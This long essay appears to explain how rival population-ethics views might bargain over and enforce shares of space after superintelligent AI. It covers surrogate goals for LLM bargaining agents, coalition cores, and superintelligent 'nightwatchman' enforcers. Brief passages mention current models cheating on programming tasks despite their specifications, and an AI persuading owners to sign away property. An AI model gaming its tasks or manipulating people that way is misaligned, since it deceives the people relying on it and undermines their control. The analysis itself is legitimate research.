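Rights could rule out some outcomes before anyone starts to negotiate. The most sweeping version lets a superintelligent AI choose only outcomes that nobody considers worse than having no superintelligence. This would let heretics veto their own punishment, but it could also block every outcome. Suppose one person believes that any superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, and would rather have none than one that neglects this duty. If even one heretic would rather have no superintelligence than be punished, no outcome is acceptable to both, however many resources there are to share.

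Cederborg suggests a narrower right. The AI would ignore a preference about any person it serves unless the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI taking it into account. Fanatics could no longer threaten heretics with the greatest punishment, so heretics would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

The rule as he states it covers only people whose wishes the AI already consults. Someone who wanted to create suffering minds for amusement, and not to hurt anyone alive today, might not violate it. Extending the rule to possible people revives the old dispute, because they cannot approve of anything before they exist. Totalists could say they want to create a trillion settlers out of concern for the settlers' well-being. A suffering-focused party would reply that this does not justify creating the million among them who will be miserable.

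A ban on creating extreme suffering, like those proposed for every settlement, avoids the question of consent and would apply whether someone creates the suffering as leverage or out of sincere cruelty. It has to be in place before the bargaining starts, since otherwise the monument-builder could demand something in return for accepting it. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would necessarily be stable and acceptable to everyone. Policing a ban across galaxies would also be a problem.

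### Refusing to give in and surrogate goals

A party could also commit itself never to pay. If the monument-builder believed this, it would have nothing to gain from a threat and would waste resources by carrying one out. But it might not believe it, or might have committed itself to carrying out its threats. In the table's second row, the suffering-focused party pays 10 units of resources, which could have prevented 20 units of suffering. If it refuses and the neighbour carries out the threat, there are 50 units of suffering. Refusing is therefore better only if it lowers the chance that the neighbour carries out the threat to below 40 per cent. If the harm were ten times as great for the same payment, the chance would have to be below 4 per cent. The commitment not to pay would also need to be known in advance, and it would not deter a fanatic who wants to do the harm anyway.

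*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a different approach, first proposed by Tobias Baumann in 2017. A party gives the AI agent that represents it an additional goal, which should concern something harmless and matter to the agent as much as its original goal. A suffering-focused party's agent might, for example, object to walls of a particular shade of green as strongly as it objects to suffering. Someone who wanted to extort resources from the agent could then threaten to paint walls instead of creating miserable minds. The agent would respond to both threats in the same way, so the extortionist would lose nothing by switching, and if bargaining failed, the threat carried out would be the harmless one.

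In the monument-builder example, the party would still give up 10 units of resources, but a failed negotiation would cause no suffering. Surrogate goals therefore make threats less destructive but no less profitable. Unlike refusing to give in, adopting a surrogate goal does not harm the other side or require the party to judge how strong its bargaining position is.

The extortionist has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. If the agent cares equally about the surrogate and original goals, the extortionist also has no reason to prefer the surrogate, which is the harmless target. The paper mentions that designers could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But if the extortionist then ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, this change could make the outcome worse.

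Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of methods called safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes these as changes to the parties' strategies that leave every party at least as well off as under the original strategies, whatever those were. The paper's own method is renegotiation between computer programs that act for the parties. If the programs would otherwise reach an outcome that is needlessly bad for both parties, they replace it with an outcome that is better for at least one party and worse for neither.

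These methods assume that the person making the threat doesn't care about the harm itself. Someone who wants heretics to suffer would not accept green walls as a substitute.

### Coalitions and the core

With three or more parties, some may reject a division that is better for everyone than the fallback, because they could do better still by leaving together. The *core* is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to leave. If *v*(*S*) is the total that a group *S* could secure without the others, a division of the whole gain is in the core when every group *S* receives at least *v*(*S*) in total.

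Suppose totalists, a suffering-focused party and nature lovers can all gain from cooperating, but none gains anything alone. For simplicity, they measure their gains in galaxies, which are worth the same to all three and can be passed between them.

| Group | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Totalists and suffering-focused party | 70 |
| Suffering-focused party and nature lovers | 40 |
| Totalists and nature lovers | 20 |
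| All three | 90 |

An equal split gives each party 30. The totalists and the suffering-focused party then have 60 between them but could get 70 by leaving, so this split is not in the core. If the totalists get 40, the suffering-focused party 35 and the nature lovers 15, no pair can do better by leaving. Many other divisions are in the core, though none gives the nature lovers more than 20, because that is all they add to what the other two could achieve.

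The Shapley value is a single division that gives each party the average of what it adds to the total over every order in which the parties could join. Here the totalists get about 32, the suffering-focused party 42 and the nature lovers 17, and this division is in the core. Tomasik notes that the Shapley value is always in the core of a *convex* game, where a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it, but doubts that real situations will always be convex. This example is not convex, since the totalists add 70 when they join the suffering-focused party alone but only 50 when they join both other parties.

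Sometimes the core is empty. If every pair could gain 70 and all three together still gained 90, each pair would insist on at least 70. Adding up these demands counts each party twice, so the three would need at least 105 in total, more than the 90 available. Under any division, some pair would do better by leaving, and the party left out could then tempt one of that pair away with a better offer.

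Spillovers make a group's gain harder to calculate because it then depends on what outsiders do. The suffering-focused party and the nature lovers would gain 40 galaxies if the totalists kept using suffering-free minds after the other two left. If the totalists instead went back to their usual minds, and the suffering-focused party considered this as bad as losing 30 galaxies, the pair would gain only 10. A threat to create even more suffering could make leaving worse than staying on almost any terms. The general agreement would then be stable, but only because the suffering-focused party was afraid to leave it.

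## Enforcing the division across interstellar distances

Even if the parties agree on a division, each needs to be able to keep its share and rely on the others' promises. This would be hard on Earth after superintelligent AI arrives, and harder once the parties live millions of light-years apart.

### Whether anyone would respect the shares

Some critics think it is absurd to expect people to own galaxies. A property right is an entry in a government's records, and it lasts only while someone with enough power backs it. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligent AI could ignore a human owner's claim just as easily.

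An AI that formally respected property rights might still persuade owners to sign their property away. If AI systems could own property, they would probably invest better than people and gradually acquire most of it. They might respect one another's holdings because fighting would harm both sides, but this wouldn't protect people who couldn't fight back. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took charge.

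One reply is that property could survive if developers succeed in aligning AI as they now attempt to, by writing a specification of how it should behave and training it to follow that document. The specification would probably require the AI to obey national law and defer to some kind of board. A chief executive who wanted it to obey him instead would need the alignment staff's help and would have to hide the change from shareholders and the government. Most people with influence over the AI would also be rich, so they would want money to keep its value. Critics answer that current models cheat on programming tasks despite their specifications, and that a document written for chatbots gives a superintelligence little guidance. A whole company might also align an AI to its own interests, even if no single executive could.

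The route this reply describes is possible but not likely. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to permanent property rights in space, yet it places the scenario that contains them between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well its author expects things to go. But a division among population views could survive without today's property law. It needs an AI that treats the agreed shares as part of its instructions, so the parties with the least influence over those instructions have the most to fear.

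### Messages that take millions of years

Suppose the AI honours the shares at first. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. The most distant galaxies would transmit digital copies of their representatives, which would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take just as long to travel back. In a trillion years, the congress could complete about 10,000 such exchanges, or fewer given the expansion of space.

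An exchange within the Milky Way would take only about 100,000 years. The Milky Way has roughly a thousandth of the supercluster's 200 trillion stars, but Tomasik does not consider a factor of a thousand decisive, and he thinks compromise within one galaxy would achieve much of what matters. A totalist should disagree, because a deal that covers a thousandth of the stars covers only about a thousandth of the value at stake.

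Even neighbouring stars are too far apart for ordinary government. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years.

The congress could send its decisions home with representatives of every party, who would check that each galaxy complied. But Tomasik sees nothing to stop a galaxy from destroying these inspectors, and doubts that the congress could ever find out what had happened to them. He suggests two ways to avoid relying on distant inspection.

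One option is to mix the parties in every galaxy, in proportion to their strength, so that they can restrain one another locally. Suffering-focused inspectors would then live thousands of light-years from the totalists' minds instead of millions. But the parties in some galaxies might fight until only one remained, and outsiders might not find out or be able to help.

The other option is to agree on everything before the first self-replicating probes leave. The parties could assign each other separate regions, or they could load every probe with the same compromise. With identical probes, nobody could gain by settling more than a fair share, because the same compromise would govern every extra galaxy. This would work only if the AI on each probe kept its goals for billions of years, which Tomasik thinks would be very difficult to ensure.

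An agreement made before departure may also be hasty. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal negotiated a partition of the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, when they had no maps and did not even agree that he had found a new continent. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagines a similar treaty in 1700, in which England gives up its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. The paper would consider that treaty illegitimate today, because the governments of 1700 did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away. The same objection would apply if someone with a person-affecting view sold a galaxy for a larger house and later came to care about creating happy lives.

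The author proposes that a superintelligent AI keep the peace on Earth and stop any country from claiming distant space too early. A commenter asked what would then happen if negotiations over space failed, since war would no longer be the last resort. On Earth, the fallback could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the galaxies. If they stay empty until everyone agrees, a suffering-focused party already has most of what it wants and can hold out indefinitely. If anyone may settle them after a deadline, totalists can refuse to agree and wait.

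People could also expand in stages. A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and then doing it again. By the commenter's count, about seven such steps would bring people to their full share of the Sun's energy, and they would still be within easy reach of one another.

### Why a share may be easy to defend

Space is *defence-dominant* if holding a region takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If attackers had to spend 100 times as much as defenders, a party with 2 per cent of all resources could hold out against the other 98 per cent by spending about half its share. The attackers would use up everything they owned trying to gain 2 per cent.

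Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, thinks war between galaxies would have this character. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that have each reached the limits of known physics, and considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers powered by a whole galaxy's stars could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without any warning. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away. An attacker there would be aiming at where a target was 5 million years before the beam arrived, so the beam would miss anything that had changed course at random.
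- Projectiles travelling at close to the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. A defender who saw one launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would have nearly 280,000 years to respond, and would only have to nudge it off course. That takes far less energy than launching it.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down before arriving, which would make them visible for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

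Good defence would have other drawbacks. Stars and planets move predictably, which makes them easy targets from any distance, so a cautious party would scatter its people and computers among billions of habitats on changing courses. Scattered computers communicate slowly, so totalists might have to give up some of their most efficient designs. People who wanted to keep the Earth much as it is would be especially vulnerable, because they would have to defend a planet.

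Suffering-focused parties and those who value untouched nature would need to station machines in their galaxies to defend them. If the galaxies were left empty, the first settlers to arrive could take them and then be very hard to remove. The machines need not be capable of suffering.

Commenters on Wiblin's video doubted the conclusion. A much richer or older civilisation might overwhelm any defence with numbers, and the analysis assumes that nobody discovers faster-than-light travel or a fundamentally new weapon. The defenders' advantage would also be smaller within a single galaxy, where attackers would have far more recent information. Tomasik's plan to mix the parties in every galaxy would therefore make inspection easier but war more tempting.

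*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses a much more pessimistic forecast by Torres, who starts from Hobbes's argument that people without a government to keep the peace fall into a war of all against all. Torres expects catastrophic wars in space and recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which is not to settle space. If Wiblin is right, conquest would seldom gain more resources than it used, so competition for resources would be a weak motive for war, but hatred of what a neighbour does could still be a strong one. A party that sees the minds in the next galaxy as an atrocity might fight even if it used more resources than it gained, though Wiblin thinks it could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources through trade.

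Whatever protects a share from conquest also stops outsiders from intervening in what its owner does there. If totalists filled their galaxies with minds that suffered, a suffering-focused party could not realistically stop them by force. Outsiders also could not free the subjects of a dictator whose government had received a fixed fraction of space, and those subjects could number as many as 10⁵². Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* warns that the initial distribution of star systems could last indefinitely if they are much easier to defend than to attack. Some owners might sell or give systems away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

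### Racing for unclaimed galaxies

If settled galaxies are hard to capture, arriving first matters a great deal. The table shows how long a probe would take to reach Andromeda at three speeds and how much kinetic energy it would carry, ignoring the time and fuel needed to speed up and slow down.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Journey time | Lead over a probe at 90% | Energy per kilogram, relative to 90% |
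|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.78 million years | none | 1 |
| 99% | 2.53 million years | 253,000 years | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2.50 million years | 275,000 years | 16.5 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens the travel time by less than 1 per cent. But the faster probe arrives about 23,000 years earlier, which may be enough time to build defences.

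In a hypothetical example, two equally strong parties can reach 100 unclaimed galaxies, and hurrying to claim them uses up resources worth 20 galaxies. If neither party hurries, each gets 50. If only one hurries, it takes all 100, for a net gain of 80, and the other gets none. If both hurry, each gets 50, for a net gain of 30. Each party does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement both hurry, and together they waste resources worth 40 galaxies.

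Forethought thinks such a race could use up much of the future's value in the worst case, but says it is unclear how quickly anyone could harvest a star's energy to speed up probes. The race might also favour those with "locust" values, who want only to acquire and consume resources, over people who would stop to build good societies. Totalists would lose the happy lives that the wasted resources could have supported. Presentists would hardly care, provided the race did not endanger people alive today. Negative utilitarians would not mind the waste itself, but would have reason to fear winners with no interest in anyone's welfare.

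### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's August 2026 proposal would put an enforcer, called a nightwatchman, inside every share of resources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *nightwatchman state*, which protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people, but does nothing else. Since punishment from another galaxy would arrive millions of years too late, the nightwatchman has to prevent violations locally.

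Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. Probes that were very slow or could not copy themselves might not need one, but Forethought does not know exactly which capabilities would be dangerous. It warns against sending the nightwatchmen later than the probes, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

In each new colony, the nightwatchman would keep enough power to defeat any challenger. It would probably have to monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligent AI systems, allowing only systems that were aligned with it or unable to interfere. It would also audit how people used computers and other resources to enforce the short universal code against theft, destruction of the universe and astronomical suffering. Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry its own copy of the nightwatchman and follow any rules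 the parties had made against racing.

The nightwatchmen would have to be almost perfectly reliable. They would guard against disasters such as *vacuum decay*, in which a change in the state of empty space destroys everything in a bubble that expands at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger this deliberately. If each of the 10²² reachable stars had a nightwatchman, keeping the total risk of such a disaster below 1 per cent would require each one to have a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 10²⁴. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make this possible.

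Suffering in one place doesn't usually spread to others, so a single failure would be less disastrous, but many small failures could add up. If one galaxy in a million escaped control, about 20,000 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies could contain extreme suffering. A totalist would weigh these against nearly 20 billion good galaxies, while a negative utilitarian would count only the 20,000.

Legitimate authorities would send the nightwatchmen new prohibitions and warnings about newly discovered ways to destroy the universe. These updates could travel no faster than light, and the expansion of space would eventually put distant colonies beyond the reach of any message. Forethought expects people to know most of the relevant physics before they leave, so it expects few scientific updates to be needed. Learning which minds suffer may take longer. If people discovered after departure that a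 common design suffered, colonies in Andromeda would go on using it for at least 2.5 million years, and colonies beyond reach would never hear of the discovery. Suffering-focused parties therefore have a strong reason to ask for more research before the first launch, even if it delays settlement for everyone.

### Earl, Andy and long-distance contracts

The nightwatchmen could also enforce voluntary contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and wants more copies of himself, while Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. They agree that Earl will spend some of his resources on hedonium and Andy will spend some of his on running copies of Earl.

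From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium. Andy could therefore cheat by using his own resources for hedonium instead of copies of Earl. Even if someone discovered this, the news would take about two million years to reach Earl, who would have been producing hedonium for Andy all that time. Andy's other trading partners might learn of it even later.

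The two-million-year delay may matter less than the difficulty of detecting cheating. If the agreement was meant to last 10 billion years, the delay is only a five-thousandth of that, so by cheating Andy would risk losing nearly all of Earl's future contributions for a small gain. The threat of ending the deal could deter him from cheating if he expected Earl to find out eventually. It would not work if Earl had made all his contributions in advance, for example by handing over a galaxy.

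Trades about suffering are harder to protect in this way. If Andy were a totalist who had promised to create only suffering-free minds, a breach could cause two million years of suffering before anyone on Earth knew of it, and Earl could not undo it afterwards. A local nightwatchman could inspect the computers and stop the breach at once. It would also make larger deals safe, because a small deposit is enough to deter cheating when detection is certain. A negative utilitarian would then have much less reason to hold back resources.

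### Permanence, shared flaws and surveillance

A bad code could become permanent, so Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before choosing the final version. It also argues that the alternatives could settle far more in advance, for example by turning everything into hedonium or by letting one wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

A flaw that all the nightwatchmen shared would be disastrous, since each would have overwhelming power over its colony. People could use several different designs, but that would raise the chance that at least one had a flaw. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would carry a 1 per cent risk of failure everywhere. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance of at least one failure would be nearly 10 per cent, though each failure would affect only a tenth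 of the colonies.

Whether one design or ten is better depends on the danger. The expected share of colonies without protection is 1 per cent in both cases, so a negative utilitarian who simply adds up suffering would be indifferent. But if one failure could lead to vacuum decay, ten designs would be almost ten times as dangerous as one.

Surveillance is the drawback inhabitants would notice most. The nightwatchman might need to watch every large industrial facility, and some people would consider the future less valuable if they could never escape monitoring. Forethought would make enforcement stricter for greater dangers, so a few people might get away with dodging taxes, but nobody could run experiments that risked vacuum decay. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, and would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could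 enforce only the narrow code.

Preventing suffering may require the most intrusive monitoring. A weapon that could destroy the universe would probably need a large facility, but a miserable digital mind might run on an ordinary computer. To find it, the nightwatchman would have to know what the computer was doing, not just how much power it used. Because the code covers only *astronomical* suffering, the nightwatchman would need fewer such searches but would not stop smaller cruelties.

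Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. Vacuum decay in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. The great majority of lives might come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But Forethought acknowledges that switching off the nightwatchmen would do nothing to prevent suffering. If 99 per cent of lives came after the switch-off, the ban would cover only one life in a hundred. The nightwatchmen could instead keep enforcing the ban on suffering and stop guarding only against dangers that could no longer spread, but this would make the most intrusive part of the surveillance permanent.

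### Which views gain and lose from strong enforcement

Suffering-focused parties and those who want untouched galaxies could gain the most, because no colony could send out unauthorised probes and their empty galaxies would be safe even without guards. A strict negative utilitarian would give up something in return, since a destroyed universe contains no suffering.

The same parties could also lose the most. If the code banned only torture, the nightwatchmen would protect the totalists' property while other kinds of suffering continued there. Outsiders would be unable to intervene, even at great sacrifice. A suffering-focused party should therefore settle what the code covers before agreeing to make it unbreakable.

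Totalists would benefit from an end to racing, protection against vacuum decay, and contracts they could rely on. Their main risks are a long delay, during which more galaxies drift out of reach, and a code that forbids their best designs. Averagists might gain mainly from the contracts, since they could pay totalists to create fewer but happier people and rely on a nightwatchman to enforce the agreement.

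Presentists would want a nightwatchman near home, where it could protect people alive today, but they would also be under its surveillance. They might reasonably ask totalists to compensate them for any burdens imposed only to protect people who do not yet exist.

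## New people, uneven growth and changes of mind

Nightwatchmen could stop theft and broken contracts, but they would keep enforcing whatever terms the parties had agreed to. Most of the people living under those terms would not yet exist when the parties signed, so the agreement has to specify what newcomers own.

### Claims by head count and fixed claims

In a hypothetical case, there are 300 galaxies and three parties of 100 people each: totalists, presentists and negative utilitarians. Everyone starts with a claim to one galaxy. The totalists then create 900 people, and the other parties create nobody.

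| Party | People at the start | People later | Galaxies if claims stay fixed | Galaxies if claims follow head count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalists | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 250 |
| Presentists | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Negative utilitarians | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |

Dividing the galaxies by headcount gives the totalists three-quarters of the other parties' galaxies. It also makes the reward for creating people absurdly large. If a galaxy can support a trillion people, as in the earlier example, the first newcomer uses a trillionth of a galaxy and adds a claim to almost a whole one. The negative utilitarians could get back to a third of the galaxies only by creating 450 people of their own, which they have no other reason to do.

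Fixed claims remove this incentive but leave 900 people, three-quarters of the population, owning nothing. Totalists might not mind, provided the founders treated the newcomers well. An actualist, who counts everyone who ever exists, would worry that most people depended on the goodwill of a few owners. Neither rule is neutral between population views. Fixed claims favour parties that want few people, since the presentists keep 100 galaxies for 100 people while the totalists have to fit 1,000 people into the same space.

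Ordinary birth rates can change population sizes a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would have over a billion people today, about three times its actual population, if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Digital people could multiply far faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, and that people can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, an equal income for everyone could then fall below what a human needs to survive.

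Under a head-count rule, even people with no interest in population ethics would gain by copying themselves. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute raised the political version of this problem when they asked for suggestions, in *Ideas wanted*, about what should happen to "one person, one vote" once people can be copied. One answer is that all copies of a person share a single vote and a single claim on resources. But copies who live different lives will gradually become different people, and an AI could generate new people who were never copies of anyone. Wherever the rule drew the line between a copy and a new person, people who wanted more claims would create minds just different enough to count as new.

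Giving each person one vote could undo other safeguards too. Under the nightwatchman proposal, everyone can vote to change the universal code, but Forethought leaves open who "everyone" includes. Requiring 95 per cent support would protect minorities only while populations were stable. If the totalists grew from 100 people to 3,800 while everyone else numbered 200, they would have 95 per cent of the votes and could repeal a ban on the kinds of minds they favour.

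One compromise would be to require anyone who creates a new person to give that person a minimum endowment from the creator's own share. Newcomers would own something, and nobody else's share would shrink. If the minimum were a twentieth of a galaxy, the totalists' 100 galaxies could never have more than 2,000 inhabitants. A population of a trillion people per galaxy would require a minimum of a trillionth of a galaxy or less. Averagists would want a high minimum if it meant better lives, and totalists would want a low one, so they would again disagree about quality and quantity.

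### Residents who reject the founders' view

The people whom the totalists create may not grow up to be totalists. Nozick, whose minimal state gave the nightwatchmen their name, described a *framework for utopia* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that bears on what those people could do. Under it, people may form communities on any principles, however strict, but nobody may impose a vision of utopia on outsiders and anyone may leave. He thought children needed to learn about the alternatives to the community they grew up in.

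Nozick also asked what people may take with them when they leave, which matters a great deal once every galaxy has an owner. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in the totalists' share become negative utilitarians:

- If they may leave but take nothing, they need another party to admit them, and the totalists can replace them.
- If they may take an equal portion per head, they leave with 30 of the 100 galaxies and can keep them empty.
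- If residents decide by majority vote, the 300 lose. With 501 they could take over all 100 galaxies.

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to enforce the code and otherwise let the inhabitants of each star system govern themselves. This is attractive, but a share then belongs to whoever lives in it. If the founders negotiated for galaxies full of happy people, a later majority could still turn those galaxies into a nature reserve.

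Founders who foresaw this would have a reason to create people who never changed their minds. Designers could make digital minds that could not doubt the founders' view, much as they could make servants who never complain. Giving residents more rights would strengthen the incentive to create residents who would never use them. A code could forbid this, but its rules would have to distinguish engineered loyalty from an ordinary upbringing, which also shapes what people believe.

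Residents' rights do not constrain a party that leaves its galaxies empty. Nobody there can outvote the founders, and the machines that guard the galaxies can have fixed goals. Settled galaxies are much harder to keep to a plan because their cultures change. If each one had a 1 in 1,000 chance per million years of abandoning its founders' view for good, about 37 per cent would still hold that view after a billion years, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 after ten billion. Totalists could also put an AI with fixed goals in charge of their galaxies, but trillions of people would then live under rules they could never change.

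### Patience and growth

Even with fixed claims, some parties will grow richer than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss an argument that altruistic values will come to dominate without persuasion or coercion. People who care about future generations save more, because savings grow and can help more people later. They may also have more children for similar reasons. If two equally rich parties both earn 5 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends enough to limit its growth to 3 per cent, the first will be about seven times as rich after a century and 15,000 times as rich after 500 years.

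Differences in saving could matter more after AI takes over all work. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that everyone would then have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same rate of return, so existing inequality would last forever. But equal returns preserve people's relative wealth only if they all save at the same rate. If they don't, more patient people can still get ahead by saving more, when few other ways to do so remain.

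Presentists have the least reason to be patient, since they do not count people who do not yet exist. Totalists and suffering-focused parties both care about the distant future, so both have reason to save. However, the totalists' inhabited galaxies can have growing economies, while galaxies that a suffering-focused party leaves empty produce nothing. A suffering-focused party could keep up by filling its galaxies with automated industry instead of people, but only if it were confident that the machines could not suffer.

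Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the success of patient values would be good. Patient people may want a very long life for themselves, or may devote themselves to a misguided ideology. If people soon make major decisions that last, patient values will not have time to win. Patience might even be a moral mistake, if future value should get less weight. The argument therefore gives totalists little assurance that their own view will grow.

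Growth by saving also has a limit. Once every galaxy has an owner and technology has stopped improving, a party can expand only by acquiring what others have. Before then, unclaimed resources matter more than saving. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance by seizing unclaimed resources within the solar system.

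Trade could let patient parties expand much faster. Someone who values each year 1 per cent less than the one before would value a galaxy delivered in 1,000 years at about 1/23,000 as much as one delivered today. If people can sell their future claims, a patient totalist could buy most of the distant future from impatient owners for very little.

### Whether people may sell their shares

The AI Futures Project's space plan would let people trade their claims, perhaps after a waiting period that the plan calls somewhat paternalistic. A critic argued in July 2026 that owners should never be able to transfer their shares, including by sale, as collateral or through a thousand-year lease. The critic's main concern is lifespan, since people soon tire of extra mansions but may not tire of extra years of life.

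Both the critic and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) cite Russia's experience in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The critic adds that many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and that Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits.

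A ban on sales would also block the trade described earlier, in which negative utilitarians gave totalists 40 of their 50 units of resources in return for suffering-free minds. Without that trade, the totalists would stick with their usual kinds of minds, and the suffering would continue.

The two parties might get around the ban by exchanging promises instead of property. The negative utilitarians could keep all their resources but promise to use 40 units to create happy, suffering-free minds. In return, the totalists would promise to create only suffering-free minds with their own 50. Total welfare would again be 765, with no suffering. The critic's ban covers indirect transfers, but whether it would rule out this exchange is unclear. Forethought thinks that if people could not trade space resources, they could probably still trade influence over how others used them, much as legislators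 trade votes.

A cap would be less drastic. Forethought suggests that society could limit people to staking, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claims in early deals. If the same cap applied to this trade, the negative utilitarians could still transfer 5 units, more than the 2.9 or so that the totalists need to switch completely. If suffering-free minds produced 7.5 units of happiness per unit of resources instead of 8.5, the totalists would switch half their resources in exchange for 5 units, which would halve the suffering. The cap would also limit concentration. Totalists who began with 10 per cent of all galaxies would reach only 19 per cent if everyone else sold them as much as the cap allowed.

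### Dividing early as insurance

The gradual growth of one party is less of a worry if the parties agree on the division before they know who will be powerful. Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a lead in AI that leaves it with 10,000 units and the other with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000. Both would prefer an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning, but a country that had already clearly won would have no reason to share.

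Totalists don't need this insurance, because they value a coin toss for 10,000 units as much as a guaranteed 5,000. But they can sell it to a cautious party. Suppose that party values resources as the two countries do. The table shows how the Nash bargaining solution would divide the 10,000 units if the parties made a deal now, when their chances are equal, or waited until one of them was 99 per cent likely to win.

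| When they bargain | Cautious party gets | Totalists get |
|---|---|---|
| Now, at even odds | 1,380 | 8,620 |
| Later, if the totalists are likely to win | 24 | 9,976 |
| Later, if the cautious party is likely to win | 9,505 | 495 |

Waiting would give the totalists about 5,235 units on average, far fewer than the 8,620 they could have for certain now. The cautious party would value the gamble of waiting at about 480 guaranteed units, compared with the 1,380 it could have now. Both should therefore want to deal early. Negative utilitarians do not need insurance either if they care only about the expected amount of suffering. But they might make a different early deal, giving resources to another party in futures where suffering is hard to prevent and receiving resources in futures where it is easy to prevent.

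Totalists have another reason to bargain early. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that bargaining today could give most people nearly everything they want, whereas the same people would be harder to satisfy once they were very rich. Everyone else should be wary of such a bargain, since they would accept little for their resources partly because they hadn't yet discovered what they might want them for.

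Forethought takes this danger seriously. People who buy insurance may regret it once they learn how things turned out, but they may also realize that their reasoning was poor from the start. Society stops children from taking on debt for this reason. Mistakes would be especially hard to recover from if people could no longer earn money by working. Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before they sign it, and letting them agree that a future AI model may void the deal if it was badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish poor reasoning from mere disappointment with the outcome.

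Courts might not enforce the deals. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and that rule would probably cover a future grant of stars. The deals are also hard to draft when nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign resources in each. In a comment on Moorhouse's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. That would avoid many early mistakes, but totalists and negative utilitarians might interpret the same principles very differently.

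### Releasing resources in stages

The parties could instead divide only part of the resources at first. One option in the AI Futures Project's plan is to release 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. The plan's critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and leave each shell beyond that to a later competition or civic process. Since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, this would leave nearly everything undecided. Between rounds, people could correct mistakes, include newcomers and take account of changes of mind.

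Temporary terms have precedents. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* reports that negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years and took four more, and that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests similar clauses under which treaties on space resources would lapse unless governments renewed them. It also suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring those resources.

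But each round would raise the same problems as the first. Forethought warns that whoever is stronger when a temporary deal expires will demand better terms, so the parties may compete for power beforehand and the original deal may collapse. The parties would also still have to choose between head counts and fixed claims. In the example with 300 galaxies, suppose they divide the first 30 equally and distribute the other 270 by head count after the totalists have created their 900 people. The totalists will end up with 235 galaxies, almost as many as if all 300 had been divided by head count.

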